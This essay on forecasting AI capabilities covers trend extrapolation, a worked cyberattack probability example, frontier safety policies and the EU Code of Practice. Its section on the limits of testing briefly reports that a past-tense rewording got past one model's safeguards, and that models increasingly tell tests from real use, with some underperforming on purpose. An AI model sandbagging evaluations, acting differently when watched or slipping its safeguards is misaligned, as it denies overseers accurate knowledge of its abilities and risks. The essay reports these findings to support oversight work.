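| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgment about research in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
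| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the causal model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The update's forecasters all now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

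The agreement between the five methods is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Most of them use data from a single company, and several use a record of only about a year. The causal model's forecast moved to a later date when Lifland and colleagues required it to match just one more measurement, an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

The faster pace that METR measured had lasted about 13 months by November 2026, so Kokotajlo's guideline would justify extending it to about December 2027. Most of the new dates fall just inside that limit. Under Lindy's law, a 13-month-old pattern has a 48% chance of changing within the next 12 months, though the change could be a further acceleration.

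The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, although the forecasters themselves call for a pause or a much slower pace. *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts* (Hendry and Mizon, 2001) describes a similar difficulty in economics. A purely statistical method may give the best forecast available without showing what a policy would do, and governments may change policy because of the forecast. A trend line through Anthropic's scores cannot show how much a limit on computing power would delay automated research. Estimating that delay requires a causal account of how much the research depends on computing power, which is one of the questions METR's public evidence leaves open.

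## Setting a degree of confidence and acting on it

Governments and companies often have to decide whether to prepare for an ability before anyone can properly estimate the effect of that decision. They still need a probability, even a rough one. How much they should trust it depends first on what kind of thing the forecaster is predicting.

### Forecasts in order of trust

The most trustworthy forecast is a developer's prediction of its own next model's loss, when the design, data and training method stay the same. The developer can test the formula behind the prediction on new models at any time, and OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4 held over a ten-thousandfold range of computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, scaling laws have held while models grew about a millionfold in size, but they are "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" and may fail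 at untested scales. A correct prediction of loss can also have little practical use. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

A forecast of a broad capability index a year or so ahead deserves somewhat less trust. The index combines dozens of benchmarks, so a surprise on one hardly moves it, and it doesn't depend much on how any single ability forms. But nobody holds the conditions fixed, and the rate of improvement has changed at least once since 2024.

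A benchmark that current models partly solve is the next most predictable. Its scores are already rising, so a forecaster can extend the trend, but there are no other benchmarks to average out the error if developers start training for it or its remaining questions are much harder than the rest. The forecast is also useful only briefly, because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked. This ranking applies to forecasts of the whole industry. A developer that slightly enlarges its own model may find a partly solved benchmark easier to predict than next year's index, as the Apple team's errors of about two percentage points suggest.

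A task on which every model still scores at chance is much harder to forecast, because the scores show no trend to extrapolate. Hints, or the finetuning method of Snell and colleagues, can extract some information from small models. Until these methods have a record of advance predictions, though, a forecaster should spread the probability over many years.

Abilities that nobody has thought to measure are the hardest to forecast. There are no past scores to extrapolate from, and nobody can ask a panel of forecasters about them. Forecasters can at most use past models to estimate how often new ones will have unexpected abilities. That estimate can still be useful. A city pays for fire crews without knowing which houses will burn, and a government can likewise pay for a team to investigate unexpected abilities.

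### A worked example

Suppose a security agency wants to know whether, within two years, AI will be able to carry out a kind of cyberattack that no model can manage today. All the numbers here are invented. The forecaster thinks that:

- the broad trend in capabilities will hold for two years with probability 0.7
- if it holds, the ability will appear with probability 0.6
- if progress slows instead, the ability will appear with probability 0.2

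The total probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. (A break in the trend could also be an acceleration, which would need a further case with its own probability.)

Now suppose researchers work out how the ability forms. If they find that current models lack only one necessary part, which usually appears with a little more scale, the forecaster might raise the 0.6 to 0.9. If they find that the ability needs a kind of training that no developer plans to use, the forecaster might lower the 0.6 to 0.1. The table compares the effect of learning how the ability forms with the effect of learning for certain what the broad trend will be.

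| What the forecaster learns | Probability that the trend holds | Probability of the ability if it holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| The mechanism is nearly complete | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| The mechanism lacks an essential part | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| The trend will hold | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Progress will slow | 0 | (does not apply) | 0.20 |

With these numbers, the agency would still be quite unsure about the attack even if it knew the trend perfectly. It would learn more from knowing the mechanism, though that would hardly change a forecast of a broad index, in which this ability is at most one of many.

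The 0.48 already reflects the forecaster's ignorance of the mechanism. If research could reveal only 0.9 or 0.1, a forecaster who says 0.6 is giving the favourable finding a 62.5% chance. With the same weights, 0.69 and 0.13 average to 0.48. Lowering the 0.48 to be safe would therefore count the ignorance twice, and so would raising it on the grounds that anything could happen.

Forecasters who don't understand the mechanism should widen their forecasts in both directions. For a yes-or-no question, this means keeping the probability away from 0 and 1. For a date, it means allowing for earlier and later arrival, so a range of 2028 to 2030 might become 2027 to 2034. Sceptics tend to forget the early end of the range. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is sceptical that AI will transform the world within a few years, but accepts that no argument for this scepticism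 is decisive. Sceptics must therefore allow that they may be wrong, and Williams thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

Whether the agency needs a sharper forecast depends on what it would do with one. Suppose an attack would cost the agency $100 million if it had not prepared, and preparing would prevent the whole loss. If preparing costs $10 million, it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1. The agency should prepare at 0.13, 0.48 or 0.69, so research on the mechanism would not change its decision. If preparing costs $40 million, the agency should prepare at 0.48 and 0.69 but not at 0.13, and knowing the mechanism would save it about $10 million on average.

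People who accept the same forecast can also reasonably act on it in different ways. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist, who may weigh security against innovation differently.

### Evidence that should change the numbers

A forecaster should give some probability to a rival curve that fits the data equally well. Suppose one curve implies an 80% chance of the ability within two years and another implies 30%. A forecaster with no reason to prefer either should say 55%. If the next measurement is twice as likely under the faster curve as under the slower one, the faster curve's share rises from a half to two thirds, and the forecast rises to about 63%. A curve invented only to fit the same points should start with a much smaller share.

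Changes in the inputs to progress mainly affect the 0.7. Computing power for the largest training runs has recently grown fivefold a year, a rate that would increase it 125-fold in three years. If growth slowed to twofold a year, the increase would be only eightfold. The *International AI Safety Report* finds no hard limit in chips or energy that would force such a slowdown before 2030, but treats investment as a major uncertainty. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million in computing power, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If the resulting models do not earn enough, companies may cut their spending sharply.

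Forecasters have a worse record on some of these inputs than on capabilities. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Most of its technical forecasts held up, including the size of the largest training run in 2024, but most of its political and cultural forecasts did not. Kokotajlo expected a great surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. *AI 2027* later forecast that China would centralise its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026, but the leading Chinese companies still compete independently.

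Nardo argues that politics, geopolitics and the economy will increasingly determine how AI develops. For example, a dispute over Taiwan could interrupt the supply of chips, and a graph of time horizons can't show how likely that is. If Nardo is right, a good record of forecasting by extending capability trends supports the 0.7 less than it did a few years ago.

Signs of partial ability mostly affect the 0.6. If a model succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts, or can finish it after a hint, the forecaster has something to extrapolate that the ordinary score doesn't provide. Evidence that some of the necessary internal mechanisms had formed would also give the forecaster something to extrapolate, if researchers knew which ones to look for. The less thorough the search for such signs, the less a failure to find them should lower the estimate.

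A failed prediction should count against the method behind it, and more heavily if the method made the outcome seem very unlikely. In a 2022 tournament, according to Williams, superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky had given at least 16%, about seven times as much. AI did reach the standard, and someone who had trusted the two equally would, on this result alone, give Yudkowsky's way of forecasting about 87% of the weight. That is too large a shift for one event, because neither forecast came from a fixed method that always gives the same kind of answer.

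Some projections have gone out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, extended the old seven-month doubling time and concluded that AI systems could complete software tasks several hours long with 80% success by 2027. METR's 80% time horizon reached three hours in April 2026. A forecaster who had relied on that doubling time should have put more probability on faster growth and widened the range of the forecast, because a rate that had fitted six years of data had just failed.

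Large revisions to a forecast are a reason to trust it less, even before anyone knows the outcome. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey in which AI researchers estimated when machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The same survey's median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Readers should not treat either date as precise to within a few years, when a year of news can move the answer by more than a decade and a change of wording can move it by several decades.

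### Company rules on testing

If nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear, a company can test for it repeatedly and leave a margin for error. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that 12 companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025. These policies typically name capability levels that could enable severe harm and commit the company to checking whether its models are approaching them.

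Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Google makes a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. For later versions, it checks copies of the model at the end of a post-training run to see whether their abilities have changed enough to require another full assessment.

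Google also sets "alert thresholds" below the critical levels, to give warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose the critical level is a score of 60% on some test, and scores have never risen by more than 15 points between assessments. An alert threshold of 45% would then give warning in time. Google says it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up.

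Alert thresholds work well for abilities that improve gradually, but badly for those that jump. To be warned of GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition, a developer would have needed a threshold of 8% or less, or tests on models of intermediate size.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. The company therefore relies on written arguments for safety, which it publishes in regular reports on its models' risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, welcomes these reports but points out that they still depend largely on what the company says about itself.

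One of Anthropic's thresholds is a break in a trend. The company will consider it met if AI capabilities improve at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and if the automation of research plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase. At twice the rate, one year brings two normal years of progress, so if a normal year's gains are worth a ninefold increase in computing power, that year's gains are worth an 81-fold increase.

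METR's estimate of the recent speed-up at Anthropic is almost exactly at this threshold, but it has a wide margin of error. So although Anthropic has a clear rule for responding to an acceleration, reasonable people could disagree about whether the evidence shows that the rule applies.

### Forecasting in the EU code

European rules also call for companies to make forecasts. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from the European Commission, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed the part on safety and security. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

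Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies divide each major risk into measurable tiers, mostly according to what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Companies must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They send the full document containing these tiers and estimates to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules.

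If the AI Office kept these estimates and later scored them, it would build a record of advance predictions about abilities that the companies' models did not yet have. Forecasters badly need such a record. The companies already have a reason to care about accuracy, because they must leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, and that margin must take account of how accurate similar assessments have been.

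Under the code, companies also run lighter tests during development, at "trigger points" they can define by time, training compute or stage of development. They run a full assessment at least before release, which must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and "emergent properties". They also gather information about general trends, for instance by forecasting the growth of computing power and the efficiency of training methods.

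The code treats uncertainty in almost the opposite way to the sceptical argument about extrapolation. Where the scientific evidence is too poor for a complete assessment, companies accept that they should consider current trends when identifying risks, which the code presents as a precaution. A trend too uncertain to support a confident prediction can still justify a cheap safeguard, just as a probability of 0.13 justified spending $10 million in the example.

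However, the timetable for reviewing safety frameworks looks slow. Companies have to review their frameworks at least once a year, or sooner if they have reason to think the frameworks are no longer adequate. At the recent rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if AI reaches human level in the late 2020s.

### Planning without a reliable date

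The *International AI Safety Report* concludes that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge and do not yet know whether new methods will change this. It calls the result an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose useless or harmful policies if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for clear evidence.

Its answer is to plan for several futures. With the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, it sets out four scenarios for 2030 and considers all of them plausible:

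- Progress stalls, and AI does tasks that would take a person hours, but unreliably.
- Progress slows, and AI becomes a useful assistant.
- Progress continues, and AI completes many professional tasks that would take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates, and AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work.

The first scenario already looks too low for software, because by November 2026 the leading models could finish about half of METR's week-long tasks. The concern about reliability in that scenario is still relevant.

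Sarma and colleagues compare planning for such scenarios to military planning, where a defence ministry prepares for an invasion it thinks unlikely if the consequences would be terrible, without waiting for its experts to agree on a probability. They recommend deciding in advance which observations should lead a government to revise its plans, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own. If METR's time horizon keeps growing at its recent rate, it will pass two working weeks in about March 2027, though at a success rate of only 50%.

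They also want forecasts that show what difference a decision would make. A minister who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a new law would reduce that chance to 10% or leave it at 20%. A pair of forecasts, one with the law and one without, would help more.

### The case against relying on tests alone

Tests find only what testers look for. Open-ended testing helps, but testers still choose where to spend their time. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that failing to find risks does not show that they are low, especially if the testers had limited access or resources. People could get past one model's safeguards just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

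A test can also miss an ability it was designed to find if the model rarely succeeds. A model that succeeds in 3% of independent attempts at an attack has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row, which could lead testers to conclude that it lacks the ability. But an attacker who made 100 such attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their true ability.

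Developers can partly allow for this by acting when a test fails to rule out a danger, without waiting for proof that the danger exists. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This approach becomes burdensome if tests can rarely rule anything out.

Monitoring after release can catch some of what testers miss. At a meeting about the EU code on 17 July, the AI Office discussed using information about how models behave in real use to complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. But by the time monitoring finds a problem, people are already using the model, and a developer that has published its parameters can't recall them.

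The most serious objection to relying on tests is that the results may come too late. A test can show that a model has an ability only once the model exists, whereas a major law typically takes years to draft and implement. Suppose hospitals need 18 months to replace vulnerable software. Even if a developer reports a dangerous hacking ability on the day it finds it and delays the release by six months, the hospitals will be exposed for a year after the release. To be ready by the release, they would have to start work a year before the test, based on a forecast.

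Few public bodies employ people to make such forecasts. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wrote that the AI Office's staff were excellent but constantly busy with urgent deadlines, so nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier and work out what they meant for the office. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit.
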